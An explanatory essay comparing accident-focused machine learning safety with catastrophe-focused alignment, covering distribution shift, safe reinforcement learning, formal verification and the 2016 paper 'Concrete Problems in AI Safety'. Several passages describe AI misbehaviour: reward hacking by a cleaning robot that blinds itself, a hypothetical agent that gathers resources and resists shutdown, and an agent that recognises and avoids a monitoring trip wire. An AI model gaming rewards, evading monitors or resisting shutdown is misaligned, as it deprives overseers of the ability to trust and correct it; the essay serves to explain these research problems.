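# Accident-focused machine learning safety and its relation to catastrophe-focused alignment

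## Two meanings of "AI safety"

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers use the name for at least two bodies of work. Accident-focused safety deals with failures in machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Catastrophe-focused alignment starts from the worry that someone will build a machine far more capable than people, give it a goal that people cannot accept, and permanently lose control of it.

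A vision system that fails in fog is a clear example of an accident. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested five small vision-language models (programs that answer questions about images) on 1,000 photographs with artificial fog of known thickness. The models had to name the object inside a red box from four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. At a visibility of roughly 12 to 16 metres, the models had lost half of their advantage over guessing. At about 2 metres, four of the five were at chance. Those four models' confidence, meaning the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer, still averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, whereas a well-calibrated model that was guessing would average about 0.25. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, and its confidence did fall along with its accuracy.

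The fog was synthetic and the models were small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to the best systems. Two other results are harder to attribute to model size. When Fauzan and Surya added an answer saying the image was too unclear to decide, the models switched to it slightly before their accuracy collapsed, so the loss of visibility affected their answers but not their confidence scores. The fog in ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially damaged pictures, corresponded to 55 to 110 metres of visibility and changed accuracy by at most five percentage points, so a model could pass that test and still fail badly in thicker fog.

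Something similar may have happened on real roads. In October 2024 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency moved the case to a fuller engineering analysis in March 2026 with a document titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers nine crashes. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software, which relies on cameras alone, did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. None of this is a finding of a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article published after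 a further crash in October 2026, treats the inquiry as ongoing and says it covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

The other case is hypothetical. Engineers build an agent, a system that takes long sequences of actions towards an objective without step-by-step supervision, and it is better than any person at planning and research. The objective they wrote leaves out something people care about. The agent acquires money, computing power and influence because these would help with almost any objective. It also resists being shut down, since that would get in the way of its objective. People notice the omission too late to correct it.

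The first case doesn't require an agent or any goal beyond giving the right answer, and nobody can run the second as an experiment. Knowing how these systems learn helps explain how the phrase "AI safety" came to cover both.

### Training, data and reward

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, developers collect examples with correct answers, such as street photographs in which people have marked every car. A training program feeds an example to the model, measures the output's error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process, often millions of times. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a car, and it is hard to tell from the finished parameters which features of a picture the model relies on.

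The examples come from particular cities, cameras and times of day. Statisticians treat them as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which describes what kinds of example turn up and how often. Write p₀ for this distribution, f for the model, and L(f(x), y) for the loss when the input is x and the correct answer is y. Training looks for a function f that makes the average loss small on examples from p₀:

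E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼p₀ [ L(f(x), y) ]

When the system is in use, its inputs come from some other distribution, p₁, and the average loss over p₁ is what matters to a driver or a patient. Training lowers that average only to the extent that p₁ resembles p₀. The difference between p₀ and p₁ is called distribution shift.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how a shift affects software that finds cars, buses, trucks and people in camera images. They trained five such detectors on 12,424 pictures of clear daytime driving and tested them, without further training, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy dropped consistently. The largest drop, at night, was 62.9% of the clear-weather value. Weather and darkness may not account for the whole drop, because the test pictures came from a separate collection, with different cameras and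 roads. Some of the more detailed results also rest on few examples. Accuracy fell most for buses, but the fog pictures contain only 23 of them.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model facing such a shift to often perform well on the new distribution, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The fog experiment shows why the second requirement matters. In Fauzan and Surya's fog formula, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−3.912 z/V), where z is the distance to the object and V the visibility. At a distance of 13.8 metres, which is typical of their pictures, and a visibility of 1.95 metres, that share is about one part in a trillion. No system could identify the object from so little light, so the model's fault is being confident in its wrong guess. A model can also do worse on the first requirement while still doing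 relatively well on the second. In the driving tests, detectors of the YOLO family lost accuracy in bad conditions, but their confidence stayed closer to the actual share of correct detections than that of the other designs did.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require correct answers, so it can be used when nobody knows the best moves in advance. An agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action or at the end of a task. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation, to raise the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. Modern chatbots typically go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict text, and developers then use people's judgements of their answers as a source of reward.

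Designers can fail to capture what they want in the reward. Amodei and colleagues illustrated this with a fictional robot. If it earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward does not account for the vase. If a cleaning robot earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. This second failure, in which an agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, is called reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. A more capable agent may well do worse than a less capable one, because gaming a reward in a dangerous way takes some sophistication.

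### Alignment and existential risk

Alignment broadly means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. In this sense, the vase and the disabled camera are small alignment problems. Catastrophe-focused alignment concerns very capable systems and is motivated by existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's long-term potential. A failure that killed thousands of people would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard but would not meet that definition.

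Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, narrowed the subject further, to extinction alone, because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone can agree that it matters. They argued that an AI system would not need human-level intelligence to threaten human survival. They also held that the AI systems in use in 2020 posed no existential risk because their abilities and range of application were too limited, but that judgement does not automatically apply to later systems.

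Catastrophe-focused research predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its best-known statement is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument: AI systems will become more agentic as they become more capable, their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, and many different goals lead to the same intermediate aim of accumulating resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried to turn such worries into a technical programme. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote its 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Much of the institute's work was mathematics and philosophy about idealised agents, because superintelligent machines did not exist.

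### One field, two fields, or two vocabularies

Accident research and catastrophe-focused alignment might be one field, in which case the fog and the superintelligent agent are examples of the same problem at different scales, and progress on the smaller one should help with the larger. They might be two fields that share little besides the name "AI safety". Or they might be one field with two vocabularies, in which people work on the same problems but talk about reliability to engineers and about survival to people worried about catastrophe.

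Definitions do not settle the dispute, because Amodei and colleagues put no upper limit on the harm that an accident can do. Harm caused by a superintelligent agent with a badly written objective would therefore count as an accident. They mentioned this scenario but argued that researchers need not invoke it and that doing so can produce "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Critch and Krueger wrote that a solution for today's systems would improve humanity's chances if it generalised to powerful ones, but could give a false sense of security if it worked now and failed later. A good part of the dispute is therefore about which methods will still work on more powerful systems. That is an empirical question, and the evidence for the most capable systems will come late.

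Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They note that the label has practical consequences, because the borders of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's results, and which of them the public and politicians treat as experts. Researchers have proposed several definitions of the field, but none has settled the argument.

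Five tests can help to tell research traditions apart, though other lists are possible. According to *The Methodology of “Research Traditions” in Larry Laudan*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan used "research tradition" to mean a set of specific theories together with the metaphysical and conceptual assumptions that their adherents share. On that view, researchers who study the same subject do not necessarily share a tradition. Laudan's idea best supports the first two tests. The other three are based on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account of the social side of a discipline.

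1. The harm that the work aims to prevent. A crash in fog and the end of humanity are easy to tell apart, but authors' stated aims are not a safe guide to their motives. Critch and Krueger observed that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller problems, and that researchers are more likely to explain it by the smaller ones for the sake of concreteness. Someone whose real fear is extinction may publish a paper about blurred photographs.

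2. Methods and standards of proof. Fauzan and Surya fixed the definition of their main measure before they ran any model, and they checked their results against blank and shuffled images. A critic can repeat the experiment. The argument about superintelligence asks a critic to find a false premise or a step that does not follow. If two groups would give up a claim for quite different reasons, that counts towards two traditions, even where the claims sound alike.

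3. People and institutions. Here the question is whether the same researchers move between the two kinds of work, and whether they share laboratories, conferences and students. Some organisations will be awkward to place. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has roots in academic work on robustness and campaigns publicly about extinction.

4. Money. A company that sells cars and a donor who fears extinction may pay for the same experiment and hope for different things from it. Common funding can hold together people who would otherwise have little to do with each other. It can also lead researchers to relabel work that they would have done anyway, so a change in the language of a paper may reveal more about its sponsor than about its content.

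5. Citation. Two literatures that never refer to each other are separate in practice, whatever their members say. The reverse is less certain, because authors also cite work in order to set it aside, as Amodei and colleagues did with superintelligence. Traffic in the other direction exists as well. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, writers who argue for catastrophic risk support the claim that AI goals will conflict with human ones by pointing to misspecified rewards in present-day reinforcement learning, which is the material of accident research.

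The tests can give conflicting results. Two groups might share a funder and a conference but differ over what would count as evidence. In such cases, the harm each group is concerned with and its standards of proof deserve more weight than the other tests, because a single large grant can change institutions, budgets and reference lists within a few years. In *Can Scientific History Repeat?*, a paper from the 1980 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Peter Barker noted that Laudan's traditions differ from mere theories partly because they last.

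## Safety-critical control and safe reinforcement learning

Control engineers and roboticists gave "safe" a technical meaning well before 2016. They specify the states that a system must never enter, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and call the system safe if they can prove that it never enters them. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, so it may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate. Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a looser definition, which allows some harm as long as the average stays under a limit.

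Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, applied the strict version to software agents. In one of their examples, a user orders a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no copy on tape. They proposed giving the agent "dont-disturb" rules, each specifying a condition it must never make false. In this example, the condition could be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. These rules override direct orders, and they called an agent safe if it is guaranteed to follow them. Under a weaker rule, "restore", the agent must tidy up after itself, for instance by recompressing files it had to decompress, unless this conflicts with its orders.

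Weld and Etzioni's agent builds a plan from actions with known effects. The planner checks the effects of each new action it considers against every dont-disturb rule. Deleting a paper that has no backup would break the rule about files, so the planner must either add a step to copy the paper to tape or find another way to free space. Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a numerical score for every outcome instead. Such an agent may have to examine every possible plan to find the best one, whereas theirs can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule.

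The guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable results. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to weaken these assumptions. They also left open whether rules of this kind are the right way to represent harm.

### Proofs about aircraft

In air traffic, an agent must avoid other aircraft that are also moving. Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1998), in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, showed how to construct provably safe avoidance manoeuvres and calculate the largest set of starting conditions from which they work. This kind of calculation, called reachability analysis, works backwards from the forbidden states. A state is unsafe if the other aircraft could force a collision whatever the first one does, and the remaining states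 form the safe set. The result covers every behaviour the model allows, including deliberate pursuit. The main drawback is the amount of computation. On a grid with 100 points for each variable, an aircraft model with eight variables needs 100⁸ points, or ten quadrillion.

ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration intended for all large aircraft, was also hard to verify because of its size. It tells a pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, choosing the instruction using a large table of scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, considered a direct proof about the table intractable. They instead used theorem-proving software to establish the positions and speeds at which a given instruction prevents any near-collision, meaning an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100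 feet vertically. They then compared these results with the table's recommendations.

The theorem assumes that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed, and that the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set acceleration. The comparison covered 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous instruction, and took about eight days on a computer cluster. Depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration, between 32 million and 899 million combinations (at most 0.14%) failed, meaning that a later instruction might not be able to correct the one in the table, although a different choice was provably safe. Some of these failures are harmless, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

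Jeannin and colleagues called the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the points they checked. The comparison still exposed unexpected behaviour in the version they examined. Amodei and colleagues praised a successful effort to verify "the entire federal aircraft collision avoidance system", which is more than Jeannin and colleagues claimed for their own work.

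Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a two-player game in which the other aircraft may also manoeuvre. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the original theorem as a test case for transferring a safety proof from one formulation of a model to another.

Neural networks need a different kind of proof because their rules aren't written by people. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that checks statements of the form "no input in this range leads to that output", and tested it on the networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft. Many networks consist largely of units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. Each unit therefore has two cases, and a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex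 splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and often it isn't. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) still describes exponential growth as the obstacle to this general approach.

Seven years later, the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which summarises a meeting of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, still described size as a serious limit. The participants also pointed to properties that have no formula. For example, nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian the way an engineer can write down "within 500 feet".

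### Limits on expected harm

The table in ACAS X came from a Markov decision process, which describes a problem by its states, the available actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The designers gave near-collisions a large negative reward and interruptions of the pilot a small one. Someone has to choose the ratio between the two, which determines how many interruptions are acceptable to avoid one near-collision.

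A constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman treated at length in a 1999 book of that name, replaces the ratio with a limit. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, for instance 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy with

the largest E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where d is the highest expected cost that the designers will accept.

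Suppose a delivery robot has two policies and may average at most 0.1 crashes per trip. The fast policy earns 10 per trip and averages 0.3 crashes, while the slow one earns 6 and averages 0.05. The fast policy breaks the limit, but the slow one leaves room for some fast trips. If the robot picks the fast policy at random on a fraction p of its trips, it expects 0.05 + 0.25p crashes per trip, which reaches the limit at p = 0.2. It then earns an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 per trip, the most it can earn within the limit.

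The usual way to find such a solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into an adjustable price. With R for a policy's expected reward, C for its expected cost and λ for the price of one crash, the learner maximises

R − λ(C − d)

and a second procedure raises λ whenever the current policy exceeds the limit and lowers it whenever the policy stays below. In the example, the constant λd is the same for both policies, so the comparison is between 10 − 0.3λ and 6 − 0.05λ. These are equal at λ = 16. At any lower price the fast policy wins outright, and at any higher price the slow one does. At exactly 16, every mixture scores the same, so even the right price gives the learner no reason to choose the 20/80 mixture. A designer who adds a fixed penalty for crashes and tunes it by hand will never land on it except by luck.

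A penalty that adjusts during training does better than a fixed one. The fast policy exceeds the limit by 0.2 and the slow one stays below it by 0.05, so the penalty rises four times as quickly as it falls. The learner ends up using the fast policy about a fifth of the time, and its average over many trips meets the limit. But training may stop while the learner is using the fast policy, which breaks the limit. With neural networks the changes are more gradual, and the same mechanism can make the number of crashes swing above and below the limit.

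An average can also hide how the harm is distributed. A limit of 0.1 crashes per trip allows one crash on every tenth trip or ten crashes on one trip in a hundred. Risk-sensitive criteria deal with this by changing what the learner optimises. It might maximise the worst possible result, penalise variance, or maximise the average over the worst 5% of trips, a measure called conditional value at risk. Maximising the worst result requires a trustworthy model of what can go wrong, and conditional value at risk requires good estimates of rare events, for which there is usually little data.

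### Learning without causing damage

An agent can crash thousands of times while learning not to crash, so Javier García and Fernando Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning separates methods that change the objective from methods that change how the agent explores. The first group includes constraints and risk-sensitive criteria. The second gives the agent outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or uses a measure of risk to steer it away from danger. Methods in the first group may produce a safe policy without preventing accidents during training.

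"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of the problems it discusses. Common exploration methods choose some actions at random, or assume that untried actions will turn out well, without accounting for danger. One alternative is to do most of the exploring in a simulator, though a simulator will miss some of what matters in the real world. Another is to let the agent explore freely wherever it could recover from even its worst action, as a small drone can when it is high above the ground. A third is to allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, so a helicopter may dive as long as that policy could still pull it out.

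In 2017, Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel introduced Constrained Policy Optimization, a method designed to keep a policy's cost within a limit throughout training. At each step, it makes the small policy change with the largest estimated gain in reward among those that keep the estimated cost within the limit. They proved a bound on how far the true cost can exceed the limit after one such step. They tested the method on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe corridor, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. It kept costs near the limit during training more reliably than the Lagrangian method they compared it with.

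Harder tests reversed that ranking. In 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot was a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine. The environments contained danger zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles, rearranged for each episode so the agent could not memorise a safe route. Algorithms without a constraint earned high rewards but committed many safety violations. Standard algorithms with a Lagrangian penalty gave up some reward and kept violations close to the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded the limit in nearly all the environments. Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in its approximations, since the theorem covered an idealised update that the tested program only approximated.

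Ray and colleagues proposed judging algorithms by their total cost over all of training as well as by the final policy. OpenAI later stopped developing Safety Gym. In 2023 Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Members of the same group later used constraints in training language models.

### Shields and barrier functions

Another way to get a stricter guarantee is to check each action before the machine carries it out, without changing the learner. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues called such a check a shield in a 2018 paper. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". They also build a simplified model of the environment, and a program works out in advance which actions in each state leave a way to keep the rule forever. The shield blocks all other actions. Because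 the guarantee does not depend on what the agent has learned, it holds from the start of training. It fails if the real environment can do something relevant to the rule that the model leaves out.

Control barrier functions do a similar job for machines that move continuously. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must then satisfy

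dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant, so h may shrink only more and more slowly as it nears zero. For a vehicle approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall, and the condition says that the speed must not exceed α times the distance. With α = 0.5 per second, the vehicle may drive at 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres away and at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. It never hits the wall. But this assumes that the vehicle can change speed at will, and a heavy lorry with weak brakes cannot. For machines with limited power, finding a function h that the controls can actually respect is the hard part.

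Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, got around this with a backup manoeuvre and tested the result on a modified F-16 fighter. Their software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at once. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path, including its end, serves as h. The software then combines the pilot's command with the command for the backup turn:

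command = (1 − w) × pilot + w × backup, with w = e^(−β·max(0, h))

Here β sets how early the software steps in. Far from any limit, w is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, w reaches 1 and the aircraft follows the backup manoeuvre, which the model predicts will be safe.

Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. When the pilot tried to turn into closed airspace, the software kept the aircraft parallel to the boundary. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, and believe they were the first to fly a method based on control barrier functions on a full-scale aeroplane of this type.

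The acceleration felt by the pilot exceeded its limit, though only by fractions of a g. The proof treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air with simple control responses, but the real controls respond in more complicated ways. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control passed back and forth between the pilot and the software. Singletary runs a company that develops such software, so independent tests would be welcome. The system supervised a human pilot in these flights, but Singletary and colleagues also intend it for AI pilots, whose mistakes may be quite different.

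### Constraints in language-model training

Language-model developers face a similar trade-off between usefulness and harm. If people rate answers on a single scale, a model learns whatever balance between the two the raters happen to apply. In Safe RLHF (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked people to compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They trained a reward model to predict the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to predict the harmlessness judgements, then used the Lagrangian method to maximise reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from about 53% to about 2.5% on their test prompts.

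Safe RLHF also limits only the average cost of a model's answers. Harmless answers get negative costs, so nine answers that score −1 can offset one that scores +9. Xiyue Peng and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and proposed Rectified Policy Optimization, which applies the limit to each prompt separately so that good behaviour on easy prompts no longer offsets bad behaviour on others.

Researchers have since used the same approach for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. SafeVLA (2025), by Borong Zhang and colleagues at Peking University, treats the training of a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements, as a constrained Markov decision process. In simulated household tasks, it cut the total cost of safety violations by more than four fifths compared with the best earlier method, without lowering the task success rate. It still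 limits only the expected cost, so its theoretical guarantee is weaker than the F-16 system's. But it works with camera images in cluttered rooms, for which nobody has equations like those that describe an aircraft.

For a chatbot, a trained model estimates the cost. A constraint on that estimate does not cover harms that the cost model fails to recognise, and training may push the language model towards answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, which is a form of reward hacking that targets the cost instead of the reward.

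### Harms that nobody wrote down

All these methods protect only against harms that somebody can state and measure. In a mild example, the F-16 lost speed rapidly during some of the test flights. Singletary and colleagues suggest that limits on its pitch and on the angle of its wings to the airflow might have prevented this, but they had set no such limits. Their model also left out changes in airspeed, because the software did not control the aircraft's speed. The software could therefore keep the aircraft within every limit it had been given while a different danger developed.

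Test pilots noticed the loss of speed, so engineers can add another constraint. That kind of repair works for machines with a narrow job. Amodei and colleagues accepted that a learning helicopter can be safe with a hard-coded command to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because its designers know the few things that can go wrong. They doubted that anyone could list every way an agent in charge of a power grid might fail. Participants in the NSF workshop wanted control systems that respond to new threats nobody specified beforehand, and listed this among the unsolved challenges. They also warned that a system that guards against an exaggerated worst case may become so cautious that it is less safe.

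A general constraint can prevent many harms that designers never thought of. For example, a robot that takes only reversible actions would not break a vase, even if nobody had mentioned vases. But useful work often requires irreversible changes. Weld and Etzioni gave the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs, and it is difficult to specify how many. A general rule also still depends on measurement, because a robot that cannot see the vase will not record that it broke it.

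Some researchers who worry about catastrophe want to use these methods anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes that a powerful AI system should come with a model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, is a co-author, so the proposal draws on people as well as methods from the verification of aircraft software. The specification is the doubtful part. A few distances and speeds cover much of what a specification for an aircraft needs, but writing down the acceptable effects of a system that can act anywhere may be as hard as writing down the right goal.

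## The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking researchers to work on keeping AI beneficial. Amodei and colleagues put the number of signatures at 8,600. An accompanying document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gives examples of worthwhile short-term and long-term research in fields ranging from economics and law to computer security. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark later published a version of it in a journal. Its technical questions include whether a system meets its specification, whether the specification is right, and whether people can still correct the system once it is running. Accidents in machine learning take up only a small part of the document.

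Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, published the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in the same year. Entrepreneurs, research institutes and a few senior computer scientists had been publicly discussing the risks of AI, and he hoped more AI researchers would share their views. He distinguished AI that handles more complex and general tasks than 2015 systems from AI that outperforms people in nearly every domain. The essay has sections on ordinary engineering, extraordinary engineering, and near-term research that serves long-term goals.

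Steinhardt, then at Stanford University, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which appeared in June 2016. His five co-authors were Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. The six credited Steinhardt's essay and Christiano's blog, *AI Control*, as inspiration for parts of the paper.

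### Where a design goes wrong

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents to include harm from wrong objectives, careless training and other mistakes in building a machine learning system. The definition excludes intended harm, so a criminal who trains a program to break into computers is not causing an accident. They listed such misuse, privacy, fairness and security as related subjects that needed their own research.

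"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often, for instance because the only reliable test is to ask a person. The system then has to guess from a small number of checks. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns from too little or badly chosen data and misunderstands its situation. In *Transcript*, a conversation that Conn (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei compared this last case to a child who presses a button on a stove without knowing that it lights a fire.

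These three kinds of mistake give rise to five research problems, which the paper illustrates with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the designer got wrong | What the robot might do | Earlier research, as of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective | Knock over a vase because that is the faster route | Little |
| Reward hacking | The objective | Cover up messes so that it cannot see them | Little, and mostly theoretical |
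| Scalable oversight | The objective is too costly to check often | Throw away a mobile phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | Somewhat more |
| Safe exploration | The learning process | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | A large literature |
| Distribution shift | The learning process | Use harsh chemicals from a factory floor in an office | A large literature |

A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list every object in the building. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest formula penalises the distance between the present state and the starting state, but a robot that minimises this distance would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better formula compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define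 for a robot carrying a heavy box, since stopping suddenly may do damage.

They also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plans for the water. Information theory offers a measure of influence called empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions A and the state S′ that follows:

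max I(A; S′)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. An agent that can only press or not press one button has two options, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if the button cuts off power to a million houses. If somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does, the formula gives the highest possible value, although the agent has hardly any effect. An agent penalized for empowerment might also break the vase deliberately to remove the option of breaking it. Amodei and colleagues presented empowerment as a sign that simple formulas can capture very general ideas about influence, and left the search for a better formula to others.

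"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly discusses the causes of reward hacking. One cause is that a cleaning robot never observes the whole office, so its reward depends on what it sees, and it can change what it sees. Another is that a measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so once a system optimises it. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a good indication of how much it has cleaned, until its reward depends on bleach and it starts pouring bleach down the drain. The paper argues that such shared causes make reward hacking a research subject and more than a series of blunders by individual designers. One of its suggestions is a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that people monitor to detect an agent that tries to exploit it. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it.

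Scalable oversight is difficult because people's wishes depend on details. In Conn's interview, Amodei gave the example of a concert ticket, which is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. A robot would be useless if it asked about every object, so it has to learn when to ask. The paper turns this into a problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a fraction of its attempts but is scored on all of them. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the reward in a random 10% of attempts. They noted that a solution would probably help reinforcement learning in general, regardless of its value for safety.

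"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly reviews existing methods for safe exploration. It suggests that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to avoid the worst mistakes. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

Their treatment of distribution shift is the most mathematical part of the paper. One established method assumes that the mix of inputs changes between training and use while the right answer for any given input stays the same. With p₀ for the training distribution and p₁ for the distribution in use, the developer multiplies the loss on each training example x by the weight

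p₁(x) / p₀(x)

If pets appear in 1% of the robot's training pictures and 20% of what it sees in the office, each training picture of a pet counts 20 times. The result then depends heavily on a few pictures, and the method can't help at all if the training set contains no pets. Amodei and colleagues also objected that nobody can test the underlying assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning. They were more interested in methods that estimate only how often a model is wrong. Such an estimate might be possible even when the new inputs are too unfamiliar for the model to answer accurately.

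The amount of earlier research on each problem varied with who had done it. Work on exploration and distribution shift came from control engineering, statistics and econometrics. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues credit an informal 2012 discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. They describe reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and they list wireheading among the subjects studied by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They thus acknowledge that two of the five problems came partly from people worried about superintelligence.

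### Between engineers and futurists

In Section 8, Amodei and colleagues compared their paper with other work on safety. They cited the verification of aircraft collision avoidance by the "cyber-physical systems community", which studies machines that act in the physical world. They remarked that this community had done little with modern machine learning, where formal proof is often infeasible. They used the term "futurist community" for the academics and nonprofits concerned with the long-term effects of AI, including the two institutes above. This group had also done little with modern machine learning, and Amodei and colleagues called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work "more philosophical" than their own.

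The paper calls for experiments on learning systems, a standard of proof it takes from neither group, and proposes some for each of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues believed that such experiments would be useful against a wide variety of risks, "both short- and long-term". Their remark about superintelligence, that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", concerns how to discuss the subject and leaves open whether the scenarios are likely. In their conclusion, they wrote that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge but that preparing for it was prudent.

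### A new method or a new vocabulary

Readers can take the paper as a real move towards empirical engineering, or as existential concerns in language that machine learning researchers would accept.

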